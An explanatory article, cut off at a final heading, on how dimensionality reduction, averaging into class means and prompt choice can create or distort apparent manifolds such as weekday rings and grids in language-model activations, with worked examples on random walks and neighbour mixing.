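# How dimensionality reduction and dimension estimates can mislead the search for manifolds in neural network activations

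## What is claimed when a manifold is found in activations?

A representation manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface in the space of a neural network's internal states, where position corresponds to the value of a concept. Researchers have reported such shapes in language models, including a circle for the days of the week, another for the months, and curved shapes for colour, age and temperature. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's output from its internal workings. If these shapes are real, they show how a model stores a concept, and moving along them may be a way to change that concept deliberately.

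Activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at it directly. Researchers reduce the data to a picture in two or three dimensions, or to a few summary numbers, and every method for doing so can create, distort or hide a shape. An artefact is a feature of a plot or estimate that comes from the method or the sampling rather than from the structure being studied.

### Activations, the residual stream and class means

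A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that hold one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Mistral 7B, an open model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a passage of 16 tokens yields 512 activations.

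The attention mechanism in each layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones. In the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train.", the activation at "Monday" can therefore contain information about "On", and the activation at the final full stop can contain information about Monday. A claim about a model's representation of Monday is thus a claim about activations at a particular layer and position.

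The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weight matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason researchers look for directions, planes and shapes instead of just examining the coordinates one at a time.

Activations for the same word differ from sentence to sentence, and researchers often average them into a class mean. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, for example, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put each of the seven days of the week into 20 sentence templates and average the 20 activations for each day. Averaging removes much of the variation between sentences, but it also removes the evidence of how widely the activations scatter. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) warn that class means can lie close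 to a line while the activations of individual tokens do not.

### The discovery of the weekday ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a model represents each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they looked for concepts that need at least a plane.

Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. They reasoned that if a concept occupies a circle, the autoencoder will tend to spread many features over the plane of that circle, because training penalizes it for using several at once. These features will point in similar directions, so grouping features by the angle between them should put all the features from that plane in one cluster.

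For GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, they took about 25,000 features that another researcher's autoencoder had learned at layer 7 and sorted them into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they ran activations through the autoencoder with all other features switched off, and dropped any token on which no feature in the cluster was active. They then plotted the rebuilt activations with PCA (principal component analysis) and inspected about 500 of the clusters by eye. Three stood out, representing weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. These clusters also scored well on statistical tests for features that don't split into simpler parts.

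Each point in the weekday plot is a reconstructed activation, coloured by its token. The points gather at the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order. Engels and colleagues plotted the second and third principal components because these show the circle most clearly. The first component mostly measures intensity, which appears in the plot as distance from the centre. The researchers suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone, in which case the ring is a view along the cone's axis.

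They found the weekdays and months again in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this time with 65,536 features and a different clustering method. They inspected about 2,000 of the resulting 2,700 clusters and saw no other obvious examples.

Looking through hundreds of plots makes it more likely that a circle will turn up by chance, but the calendar order is strong evidence that this one did not. Seven labels can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and only one of those is the calendar order. Engels and colleagues also tried the procedure on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. That test shows that the procedure can find a circle that exists, but doesn't measure how often it would produce one from data without any. A failed search is also weak evidence that there is no manifold. *Do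 Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity between feature directions may not be enough to find every manifold.

### What the methods take in and give out

PCA and the other methods all start from a set of vectors, usually activations or class means, but they return quite different things.

- PCA returns a series of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and the coordinates of every point along each direction. A plot usually shows two of these components, and the explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies in them. The picture is a flat projection, so two points that coincide on the page may be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out.
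- t-SNE and UMAP return a position in two or three dimensions for every point, chosen so that near neighbours stay near. The axes of the resulting map have no meaning of their own. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a paper on choosing training material for language models, uses UMAP only as a step before clustering and explicitly "not as visual evidence of global geometry".
- Persistent homology returns a list of connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, with the distance threshold at which each one appears and the threshold at which it disappears. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) gives the usual reading, in which features that persist over a long range of thresholds belong to the shape from which the points came.
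- Intrinsic-dimension estimators return a number: how many coordinates one needs to say where a point lies within the data. For a ring the answer is one, although the ring needs a plane to lie in. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe the similar case of responses that depend on two variables, which lie on a two-dimensional surface even if that surface curves through many more dimensions. PCA finds the larger space that contains the surface.

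### Three claims about one plot

Researchers use the word "manifold" for claims of very different strength. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. Chung and Abbott note that real neural data often don't meet this definition, because the data are noisy and experimenters sample only some of the possible inputs. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", and in a footnote apply it to curved structures on which representations appear to lie. In their main text, however, they define manifolds as curved structures with causal efficacy, which assumes that the shape affects what the model does. Separating these claims makes the evidence easier to judge.

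The claim of arrangement is that the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a loop in the full activation space, not only in the plot.

The claim of continuity is that positions between the observed points also have meaning. A position halfway between Monday and Tuesday would stand for something intermediate, perhaps late Monday night, or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant. Gupta and colleagues call this the continuous manifold assumption. They argue that establishing it requires showing that activations occur naturally between these points and that they affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values of the concept would.

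One claim is that the model uses the arrangement of its activations to compute. For example, a model that represents the days of the week on a ring might work out "two days from Monday" by moving two sevenths of the way around it.

Continuity and use both require an arrangement, but an arrangement doesn't guarantee either, and each can hold without the other. A model could do its arithmetic by stepping around seven separate states with nothing in between, or it could place late Monday between Monday and Tuesday but do the arithmetic some other way. Engels and colleagues argued for all three claims, testing continuity with time-of-day prompts and use with interventions on the activations.

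### Where the errors come from

The dimensionality reduction method is one source of error. A projection can flatten a shape or bring distant points together, and a map that preserves neighbourhoods can distort the relative positions of points that aren't neighbours. The picture also depends on settings, such as which principal components to plot.

Errors also come from choosing which tokens, prompts, layers and positions to include, and whether to average them. An empty gap between two days is weak evidence of discreteness if none of the prompts could have produced an activation there. In the Mistral 7B plot, Engels and colleagues found that the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, so whether that gap looks empty depends on whether the word is included. Its position doesn't settle whether the representation is continuous, because "weekend" refers to both days together, not to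 a moment between them.

Finally, a reader can take a correct plot as evidence of something it doesn't show. This is the main danger for claims about continuity and use. Better projections and larger samples won't remove it, because a plot of where activations lie contains no information about how later layers respond to them. Claims about arrangement are more vulnerable to errors of method and selection.

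### How each claim could be false while the plot stays the same

A researcher who is free to choose any plane of projection can draw a ring of weekdays from data in which the days have no arrangement. If a model kept every pair of the seven class means at the same distance, no day would be closer to any other, and the days would have no order. But seven equidistant points span six dimensions, and some plane in that space shows them as a regular heptagon in calendar order. If the days are numbered *k* = 0 to 6, projecting onto this plane gives day *k* the coordinates cos(2π*k*/7) and sin(2π*k*/7), up to a change of scale. The same construction works for any other numbering, so there is also a plane in which the days form a ring in alphabetical order.

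A reader could detect the trick because the plane would contain only a third of the variance among the class means, and the means would all be equally far apart in the full space.

There is good evidence against this possibility for the actual weekday ring. Engels and colleagues looked only at the first few principal components, a far narrower choice than all possible planes. Gupta and colleagues went further and used the class means in the full residual stream. For every ring they fitted, they checked that the shortest round trip through the seven means visits the days in calendar order. If all orders were equally likely, each check would have a 1 in 360 chance of succeeding. For weekdays, arrangement is the best supported of the three claims.

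The seven weekday means could lie on a circle even if the model's activations didn't form a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues drew their ring by fitting a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, exactly through the seven means. The curve between the means is interpolated, so it would look the same whether or not the model ever produced an activation there. It would also be smooth if the days were in scrambled order. Engels and colleagues noted that the plots from their autoencoder clusters are empty between adjacent days. Gupta and colleagues tested how the model responds to positions along the curve and where activations from natural text fall, and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring. They don't dispute the circular arrangement, and they caution that weekdays may be unusually discrete because the concept has only seven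 values. They leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

The claim that the model uses the manifold could also be false without any change in the plot. GPT-2 has a clear weekday ring, yet when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 correctly. Guessing a day at random would get about 7. The ring may have some other role in GPT-2, but it doesn't produce calendar arithmetic. A circle also doesn't need a computational purpose to form, since Gupta and colleagues cite recent work in which correlations in the training data are enough to produce cyclical arrangements.

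Llama-3.1-8B is a harder test because it can do the arithmetic. It answers 92% of weekday questions correctly when the step is at most seven days. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the circle at the weekday token across the model's layers. But the model does the addition at the last token of the question, around layer 18, in base 10. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. At that last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete.

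A PCA plot of the weekday tokens would look the same whether or not the model did its addition by rotating around the circle. The circle may still have a more modest use, carrying the identity of the day to later layers while the addition happens elsewhere.

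## Why does PCA draw curves and circles?

The way PCA is calculated tends to produce a circle or an arc when data points have an order and become steadily less alike the further apart they are in that order. Representations of the months meet this condition in many language models, but so do the points of a random walk, which don't represent any concept.

### From similarities to a picture

Suppose a researcher has *n* activations, each a vector of *d* numbers. PCA first subtracts the average vector from each one, so their centre is at the origin. The inner product of two centred points is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is positive when the points lie in roughly the same direction from the centre and negative when they lie in opposite directions. The Gram matrix *G* is the *n* × *n* table of these inner products.

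An eigenvector *u* of *G* is a list of *n* numbers, one per point, that *G* only rescales, so *Gu* = *λu*, where *λ* is the eigenvalue. Each principal component *k* corresponds to one eigenvector *u*ₖ with eigenvalue *λ*ₖ, and the first component has the largest eigenvalue. If *u*ₖ has length 1, point *i* has the coordinate √*λ*ₖ · *u*ₖ(*i*) on component *k*. The component's share of the variance is *λ*ₖ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

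Textbooks often start from the *d* × *d* covariance matrix instead. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) uses the Gram matrix because it simplifies the algebra. The Gram matrix also makes clear that a PCA plot depends only on the inner products between points, not on the labels or their order. Two data sets with the same Gram matrix give the same plot, up to rotation and reflection.

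### Why the components are waves

Suppose *n* points form a closed cycle, and the inner product of two points is a function *g*(*m*) of only the number of steps *m* between them. Then each row of the inner-product matrix *G* is the row above it, shifted cyclically by one place.

Now let *G* multiply a wave that completes *k* whole cycles on its way around the points, with the value cos(2π*kj*/*n*) at point *j*. At point *i*, the result is a weighted sum of the wave's values at all the points. The point *m* steps ahead and the point *m* steps behind have the same weight, *g*(*m*). The identity cos(*A* + *B*) + cos(*A* − *B*) = 2 cos *A* cos *B* turns each of these pairs into the wave's value at *i* times a constant. The whole sum is therefore the original wave multiplied by

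*λ*ₖ = Σₘ *g*(*m*) cos(2π*km*/*n*).

So the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency is another, with the same eigenvalue.

If similarity declines smoothly with separation, the slowest pair of waves (*k* = 1) usually has the largest eigenvalue. The first two components then give point *i* the coordinates cos(2π*i*/*n*) and sin(2π*i*/*n*), times a common factor, so the points form a perfect circle. How similarity declines affects the circle's size and share of the variance, but not its shape. A three-dimensional plot adds one wave from the next pair. This wave rises and falls twice on each lap and bends the circle into a saddle, which *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) calls a "Pringle".

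The mathematics also applies outside neural networks. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derived a similar link between principal components and waves for physical systems on a regular grid.

In an open sequence, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, the two ends don't meet. The *k*th component is then approximately a series of half-waves, with value cos(π*kt*/*n*) at position *t*. The first component runs from one extreme to the other, and the second runs there and back. Because cos 2*θ* = 2 cos² *θ* − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which researchers often call an arch or a horseshoe. Circles and parabolas of this kind are both Lissajous curves, the paths of a point whose coordinates are each a wave.

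### A random walk under PCA

A random walk starts at the origin and adds an independent random step each time: *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *ξ*ₜ. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. The walk therefore meets the condition for waves even though its steps are random.

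The sizes of the components follow from a short calculation. Let *D* be the matrix that recovers the steps by subtracting each position from the next. If the steps are perpendicular and have length 1, *G* is the inverse of *D*ᵀ*D* for centred data. Multiplying a list by *D*ᵀ*D* doubles each entry and subtracts its two neighbours, with a small adjustment at the ends. Applied to a half-wave, this returns the same half-wave times 2(1 − cos(π*k*/*n*)). Since *G* is the inverse operation, its eigenvalues are the reciprocals:

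*λ*ₖ = 1 / [2(1 − cos(π*k*/*n*))] ≈ *n*² / (π²*k*²).

The variance of component *k* is thus proportional to 1/*k*². The sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6, so component *k* accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the total variance. The first component accounts for about 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve components together account for about 95%, even though the walk takes every step in a new direction.

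Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this result by a slightly different route and tested it on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The projections generally differed from the predicted Lissajous curves by less than the width of the plotted lines. The shares of variance also matched the prediction, except for small deviations at the extremes caused by the walk's finite size. The result doesn't depend on a particular distribution of steps, as long as the steps average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

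The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* shows that PCA makes a random walk look smoother as the dimension grows. In five dimensions, the first two components still look random. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, an arc begins to appear, and in 500 dimensions the walk seems to cross the plot from left to right with a single smooth turn. The post also reports, anecdotally, that researchers plotting activations across layers have taken the first component for something that builds up with depth and the second for something that peaks in the middle layers and then fades, but a random walk gives the same picture. The comparison is apt because the residual stream is also a running sum, and attention may make activations at successive tokens drift in a similar way.

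The turning point of such a curve can still carry information. A commenter on the post argues that when a process develops in stages, the turn in the second component tends to line up with the midpoint of that development, which may differ from the middle of the recording. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised treating it with caution.

The waves fade if the walk's position soon stops depending on its earlier positions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein shortened this dependence by adding a pull towards a central point. Over 1,000 steps, a pull of 0.0001 of the distance to that point per step left the curves almost unchanged. At 0.001, where the dependence lasts about as long as the walk, the curves started to differ visibly from those of a walk with no pull, and at 0.1 they were unrecognizable. A clean Lissajous curve is therefore evidence that similarity extends over much of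 the sequence.

Researchers saw these curves before they could explain them. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, an essay, recounts that a 2016 paper applied PCA to snapshots of a network's parameters during training and found puzzling oscillations. A 1994 book on human genetics had found periodic patterns in the same way. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, so the curves themselves were not informative. But the first component held more variance than a random walk would give it, which they took as a sign that training moved the network in a consistent direction over long stretches.

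### Smoothness and shifts

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn described two common properties of data that cause PCA to produce waves. One is smoothness, where measurements close together in time or space have similar values. The other is a shift, where the same brief signal occurs earlier in some recordings and later in others.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, compares the effect of smoothness to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow waves in a signal and removes the fast ones. PCA finds the few patterns that account for the most variance, and in a smooth signal these are slow waves. Many unrelated signals have similar slow waves and therefore similar principal components, so researchers can't infer that similar components have the same cause.

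In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) shows how shifts affect PCA. He drew 50 random numbers and repeated each one five times to make a jagged list of 250 values. He then made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount, and applied PCA. The leading components are sine and cosine waves, although the original list has no periodic pattern. When plotted on a matching pair of components, the copies form a circle, and each copy's position depends on its shift. The circle reflects a real cyclic variable, the size of the shift, but the waves are not evidence that the list itself oscillates.

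Dyer and Kording also illustrate the problem with three data sets that have identical principal components: a bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several such clouds, and points along the outline of a dinosaur. They conclude that any result from dimensionality reduction "is compatible with a large family of potential realities".

### Seven points on a perfect circle

Even when the data contains a circle, a PCA plot doesn't show how much of the variance the circle explains.

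Suppose seven points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each is then moved a distance *b* in its own direction, perpendicular to the circle's plane and to the other six directions. If the points represent weekdays, the circle could represent position in the week, and Monday's displacement could represent everything else that distinguishes the word "Monday" from the other names.

After centring, the seven points span six dimensions. The private components contribute *b*² to all six eigenvalues, and the circle contributes a further 3.5 to two of them. The share of variance in the plane of the circle is therefore

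(7 + 2*b*²) / (7 + 6*b*²).

The two eigenvalues that belong to the circle are always the largest, so PCA draws a perfect heptagon for every value of *b*.

| Length *b* of the private component | Variance in the plane | True distance between adjacent points | True distance between points three steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.66 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 41% | 4.33 | 4.67 |
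| Seven equidistant points, no circle | 33% | all equal | all equal |

In the plot, points three steps apart always look 2.25 times as far apart as adjacent points. When *b* = 3, the true ratio is only 1.08, so Monday would be almost as far from Tuesday as from Thursday. The heptagon gets larger as *b* grows, with a radius of 1.13 for *b* = 1 and 1.89 for *b* = 3, but this means little to a reader who doesn't know the size of the original circle. A reader can tell these cases apart by the explained variance, but not by the shape of the plot alone.

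For equidistant points, however, all six eigenvalues are equal, so no single plane captures the most variance, and rounding errors or noise determine which one PCA returns. That plane is unlikely to show a ring in calendar order. When *b* = 3, the eigenvalues are 12.5 for the plane of the circle and 9 for each of the other four dimensions, so PCA still finds the circle in noiseless data. In real data, measurement noise can tilt or break up the ring once it changes the eigenvalues by about as much as the gap between them.

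A long random walk in many dimensions has 76% of its variance in the first two components, more than the seven points have when *b* = 1. So a high share of the variance doesn't prove that a shape is meaningful either, and researchers need other evidence to learn what produced the arrangement.

### Circles that come from language

PCA can draw the same waves when the similarities between points reflect a real concept. Several 2026 papers trace the circle of months to models' training text.

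In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took chunks of Wikipedia text and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Names of months close together in the year tended to appear in the same chunks. When the researchers applied PCA to the 12 month-name columns of this data, with no neural network involved, the months formed a circle. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each chunk's 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. The directions it learned for the months also formed a circle.

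But a network doesn't have to preserve such a circle. Prieto and colleagues built artificial data with 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, and trained autoencoders of different sizes on it. A nonlinear autoencoder with fewer than six internal dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead. With 12 dimensions, it could give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the circle disappeared from its weights. This last case corresponds to the seven equidistant points. So a learned circle depends both on the correlations in the data and on how much the network has to compress the features.

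In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked out the mathematics for word embeddings, the vectors that simple models learn for each word from how often words appear near each other. For each pair of words, the researchers measured how much more often the two appear together than they would by chance. Training makes the inner products of the word vectors approximate these values, so the table of values is approximately the vectors' Gram matrix. If the value for two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components of the months must be waves.

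They predicted half-waves with slightly irregular frequencies for calendar years, which form an open sequence. They found that the measured similarities decline roughly exponentially with separation, which implies that the variance of a component with frequency *k* is proportional to 1/(1 + *σ*²*k*²), where *σ* sets how far the similarity extends. At high frequencies, this is the same 1/*k*² decline as in a random walk. A smooth curve of years whose components shrink as expected therefore can't by itself distinguish a representation of history from random drift.

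The irregularities in the curve are better evidence. In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found kinks at the years of the two world wars. They attribute these to the large number of articles about those years, which disturbs the otherwise regular pattern. A generic smooth process would not be expected to produce kinks at those dates.

They also tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months together. They reset all the month-to-month values to the level expected by chance and recomputed the embeddings in 1,000 dimensions, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left out "May" because of its other meaning, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal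 words were enough to restore the order, but number words weren't. The circle is therefore probably not just a by-product of lists of months.

Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis of months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. A table of values that depended only on the time between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in the actual table. The first four components matched the two predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. When they shuffled the names of the months, the average fell to 0.35. This comparison matters because the researchers could rotate the prediction to fit the data, which improves the match even for meaningless labels.

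The proofs cover word embeddings, not large language models. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and found similar curves for months and years. This similarity is weaker support than a proof, because several processes produce such curves. The activations also had features unrelated to time. Years with the same final digits had similar activations because Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits.

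### Ripples in a curve of character counts

The faster waves can be as informative as the circle or arc. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisted curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. Researchers call its twists ripples. The average for each count was similar to those of its neighbours, pointed away from those of counts somewhat further along, and was similar again to those of counts further away still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing,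 after a similar effect in signal processing.

PCA can produce ringing on its own. In a toy calculation, Gurnee and colleagues took 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. When they kept only the top five eigenvectors, ringing and ripples appeared. The original similarities had a narrow peak, which takes many fast waves to describe. The five eigenvectors they kept are slow waves, which overshoot on either side of the peak.

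Their evidence that the ripples belong to the model doesn't depend on a PCA plot. They trained 150 linear probes, simple classifiers that read the character count from an activation, and found ringing in the similarities between the probes. They also found it among the directions of features extracted by a separate method. They argue that the model itself compresses the counts into a few dimensions, because a straight line would not separate neighbouring counts enough and 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions.

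A simulation supported this explanation. It placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let them move. The points settled into a rippled curve without any use of PCA. Interventions in the six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke lines, so the curve of character counts also matters to the model's output.

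Researchers had reported that some language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that in five of seven models, the principal components came in groups of three, five and seven. These groups play the same role on a sphere as pairs of waves do on a circle. A plot of the first group shows the familiar sphere but leaves out the other two groups.

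### What PCA does and does not invent

PCA can't make neighbouring points similar, and it doesn't use the order of the months. If the labels fall in calendar order around a ring, the activations must contain some cyclic similarity, unless the researcher searched through many planes or the order arose by chance. The similarity may be slight compared with the other differences between the points, as in the example with *b* = 3.

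The picture is simple because PCA keeps only two components, which removes the private components and the faster waves and turns a rippled curve into a smooth circle. A round ring is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes a concept as an angle. In an open sequence, steady progress along the first component and a turn in the second are not evidence of a trend in the model, because a random walk has both.

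PCA also can't show why activations are similar. Activations from consecutive tokens in one passage may form an arc because they share a context. But shared context can't explain why March lies closer to April than to September if each month's activation comes from a separate prompt with the same wording.

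## How do token choice and averaging shape the picture?

In most studies of language models, researchers choose the prompts, pick a token in each one, and average many activations into a few class means before running PCA. They therefore apply PCA to these means rather than to individual activations, and their choices of prompts, tokens and averaging can create a shape or hide one.

### What averaging removes

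The variance among activations consists of the variance between class means and the variance within each class. PCA on class means captures only the variance between them.

Suppose the seven weekday means lie on a circle of radius 1, and the squared distance from an activation to its own mean averages 9. The circle then accounts for only a tenth of the variance among activations. A plot of the means would still show a clean ring and explain 100% of the variance among the means.

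Averaging also leaves some noise. With 20 independent examples per day, each estimated mean would typically differ from the true one by about 0.67, two thirds of the circle's radius. With 1,000 examples, the error would be about 0.09.

A class can also contain several clusters. For example, "May" is both a month and a verb. If half of its occurrences are verbs, the class mean lies midway between the two clusters, perhaps in a region where the model never produces an activation.

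Averaging activations by class can make them seem to vary continuously even when they form only two separate groups. Suppose all activations lie in two tight clusters, A and B, and eleven classes draw 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100% of their members from B. The eleven class means will be evenly spaced along a straight line from A to B, and the first principal component will contain all of their variance.

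Bassi and Tomar's warning about class means applies to their own bracket experiment, in which they averaged the activations for each nesting level from 0 to 10. In the middle and late layers, the first principal component accounted for more than 90% of the variance among the means. But at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the means for levels 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and level 0 stands apart. One unusual class can put most of the variance into a single component even if the other classes don't form an orderly scale.

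Bassi and Tomar still find class means useful because they show how a model distinguishes the values. They also replaced an activation's position along the top three components with that of an activation from another class. This reduced the accuracy of linear probes at least 28 times as much as the same replacement along random directions. The components therefore contain much of the information about the value.

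### A grid learned from a prompt

The best-studied example of these problems is a grid of words. In *ICLR* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues asked whether a language model can learn a new arrangement of familiar words from its prompt alone.

In one experiment, researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated random walks, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words. They took the activations after layer 26, averaged them for each word over the most recent 50 tokens, and applied PCA to the 16 means. As the prompt grew longer, the means came to form the grid.

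The model also learned to continue the walk. Park and colleagues measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to valid next words. Accuracy began to rise quickly just after the distances between neighbouring words' means reached their minimum. They concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to make good predictions.

They also considered whether the model was just copying from the prompt. One version of their copying baseline counted a word as solved once it had appeared in the prompt, and the other once it had appeared twice. Neither matched the model's learning curve. But both versions assume perfect recall from that point on, so the mismatch doesn't rule out copying that becomes more reliable with repetition.

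### Copying and neighbour mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that copying explains both the accuracy and the grid. The post appeared in the blog-post track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Each layer's attention mechanism has several heads, which follow different patterns. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one. An induction head attends to the words that followed earlier appearances of the current word. Together, these heads form an induction circuit. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model predicts "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying produces valid steps without any knowledge of the grid.

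To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated random text. He then ablated the top heads by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the accuracy again.

| Ablated heads | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
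| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid was still visible without the top 32 induction heads, even though accuracy fell by more than half, so a visible grid isn't enough for good predictions. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, the grid lost its spatial order.

Arditi attributes the grid to neighbour mixing. A previous-token head adds some information about the preceding word to each activation, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. The class mean for "apple" averages over many occurrences, so it contains "apple" plus roughly the average of its neighbours. Neighbouring words therefore have similar means.

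He tested this idea without a language model. He drew 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each place on the grid, and PCA showed no structure in them. He then added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid.

Individual activations from the model also fit this explanation. Arditi took the last 200 activations of a walk and plotted them in the plane of the class means. The activations for each word split into clusters according to the previous word. Activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the means for "math" and "plane", and those after "egg" between the means for "math" and "egg". The class mean for "math" therefore averages over several clusters, so a plot of the 16 means hides the pattern that best shows how the grid arises.

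### A ring from seven unrelated vectors

The same step turns unrelated vectors into a ring. Take seven perpendicular vectors **e**₀ to **e**₆, each of length 1, and arrange their labels in a cycle. Then add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

**x**ᵢ = **e**ᵢ + ½(**e**ᵢ₋₁ + **e**ᵢ₊₁).

The inner product of two mixed vectors is now 1 for adjacent labels, 0.25 for labels two steps apart and 0 for labels three steps apart. It depends only on the number of steps, so the principal components must be waves. Mixing multiplies a wave that completes *k* cycles by 1 + cos(2π*k*/7), and the variance by the square of that number:

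| Cycles *k* | Variance of each component | Share of variance for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The first two components therefore show a perfect circle that accounts for 81% of the variance, although the original vectors had no order. With twelve vectors, one for each month, the circle is also perfect and accounts for 50% of the variance.

The arrangement exists in the full space, so it isn't an artefact of PCA. Adjacent points are 1 unit apart, points two steps apart are 1.58 apart, and points three steps apart are 1.73 apart. A researcher who measured these distances would correctly find a ring, but would be wrong to infer that the model had computed a cycle, because each vector had only been mixed with some of its neighbours.

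Park and colleagues also showed models a ring of unrelated words, using a list of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Only every second word is sure to follow one of its neighbours, so mixing should be about half as strong. In the example with seven vectors, halving the neighbours' weight reduces the circle's share of variance to 61% but doesn't change its shape.

### Two rings at once

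In another experiment, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring and prompted the model with pairs of neighbouring days from it. The first two principal components still showed the normal calendar ring, while the third and fourth showed the new one. They concluded that the model represents the new order, but that the new order doesn't dominate the old one.

Neighbour mixing can produce this result too. Suppose the days start on a calendar circle of radius 1, each with a private component of length 1, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the new ring links each day to the days two steps away, and that neighbours are mixed at half strength. The calendar ring then appears in the first two principal components, with 64% of the variance, and the new ring appears in the next two, with 31%. The new links form a seven-pointed star when drawn on the calendar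 ring, as Park and colleagues saw.

The calculation assumes a very regular new order and perpendicular private components, so it shows only that mixing is a possible explanation. Still, the weekday example shows that local mixing can leave two arrangements in separate planes, which affects how to read a later experiment. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two graphs in separate principal components. The paper argued that copying local transitions would instead give a single blended picture. Separate planes found this way will always be perpendicular, because PCA makes all its components perpendicular to one another.

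### Why the grid appears late

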